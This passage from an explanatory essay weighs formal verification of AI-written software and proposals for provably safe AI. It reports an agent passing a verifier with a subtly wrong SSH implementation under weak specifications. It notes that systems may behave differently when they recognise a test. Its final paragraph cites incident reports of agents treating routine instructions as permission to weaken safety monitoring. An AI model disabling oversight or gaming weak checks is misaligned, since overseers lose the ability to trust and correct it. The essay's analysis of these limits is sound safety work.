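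Vempaty and colleagues then tested their own system, which requires every proof to refer to a specification. Of the programs it accepted, 11.5 percent failed hidden tests on one set of problems and 14.8 percent on another. They illustrate the problem with a gap like the one in Manna and Waldinger's largest-number example. If the specification requires only that the result not be negative, a program that always returns 0 passes. Bursuc and colleagues found similar problems in the successful solutions they inspected by hand, where about 9 percent of the specifications were too weak and another 15 percent were poor translations of the originals.

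Philipp gives the best example from realistic software. SSH, a standard for secure connections between computers, makes each encryption key by scrambling four values in a fixed order. The agent swapped two of them, and the verifier accepted every proof because no specification mentioned the order. When the agent's program connected to OpenSSH, a widely used and independently written program, the opening exchange succeeded but the first encrypted message failed. Two copies of the agent's program would have communicated without error, because both would have used the same wrong order.

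A rule-based generator has the same weakness, as AutoFilter's incomplete specifications showed. But its builders write the specification once for a whole family of programs and can correct it as users report problems. With a language model, somebody has to write or review a new specification for each unusual request. The clinic would probably ask the model to draft it, and would then be trusting the model again unless a person could read the draft.

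### Should AI systems come with guarantees?

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) base a broader proposal on checking the output instead of the generator. In *Provably safe systems*, they propose chips that run a program only if it carries a proof that it obeys a safety specification, much as Necula and Lee's operating system required of packet filters. AI systems would write the programs and the proofs, and people would keep control of the specifications, with AI to help them. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the programs in use will generally not be neural networks, because the inner workings of language models appear "far too messy to lend themselves to easy formal verification".

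This approach resembles the case for expert systems because it relies on explicit code that people and tools can examine. But learned models do the work that McDermott and his successors did by hand, and the generator itself is opaque, which is what supporters of written rules object to.

The maintainer of Hypothesis welcomed verified software but doubted that explicit programs could match machine learning at the tasks it does best, presumably including image recognition. If that is right, people who followed a rule requiring explicit code would have weaker systems than their competitors. The objection matters little for a booking program, which is explicit code however it is produced.

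Dalrymple and colleagues set out a more general scheme, which needs a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, the specification defines which effects are acceptable, and the verifier shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model. For a pump that gives a patient a drug, the world model would describe how the amount in the blood responds to each dose, and the specification would set a maximum. The verifier might prove that the pump never exceeds the maximum, or that the chance of exceeding it is below some limit. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone cannot support such claims for powerful systems, because a system might behave differently when it recognises a test.

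Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, replied that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers proved that the software of NASA's Perseverance Mars lander was free of certain internal faults, but they proved nothing about the landing. By one analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk of a Mars mission. For other dangers, Dickson thought nobody could build the world model. Tegmark and Omohundro had proposed DNA-making machines that provably cannot produce anything harmful. Dickson argued that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating a human body for years, whereas a leading simulation in 2022 covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. Dickson also doubted that anyone could collect the starting data, or that AI would solve these problems before the dangers arrived. Even a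 sound proof about a machine would not show that the physical machine matched the one in the proof.

One commenter thought Dickson had attacked a stronger claim than the one Dalrymple and colleagues made. The examples Dalrymple and colleagues gave included a machine that provably cannot make certain listed pathogens, and proving this does not require simulating a body. In the discussion of Dickson's essay, Omohundro replied that engineers don't have to prove things about arbitrary systems because they can design new ones to be provable. He added that a trusted checker can then accept designs from an untrusted AI.

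The two sides do not disagree much about ordinary software, since Dickson recommended more verification of program code. How much verification can achieve depends on how much of what users care about happens inside the program. The clinic can prove that its calendar never contains overlapping bookings, but not that a reminder reaches the patient, because that depends on a telephone network and on the patient having kept the same number. For reminders, it can at most prove that the program sends the right text to the number on file.

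Another commenter pointed out that harm to other people's systems is harder still to rule out. A proof can show that a program never reads outside its own memory, but proving that it never triggers an unknown bug in someone else's database with innocent-looking requests would require a specification that describes every such bug in advance. A language model run as an agent also takes actions while it works, and checking the code it writes does not cover those actions. OpenAI's published incident reports, which ABC News covered in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), include cases of agents that took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.
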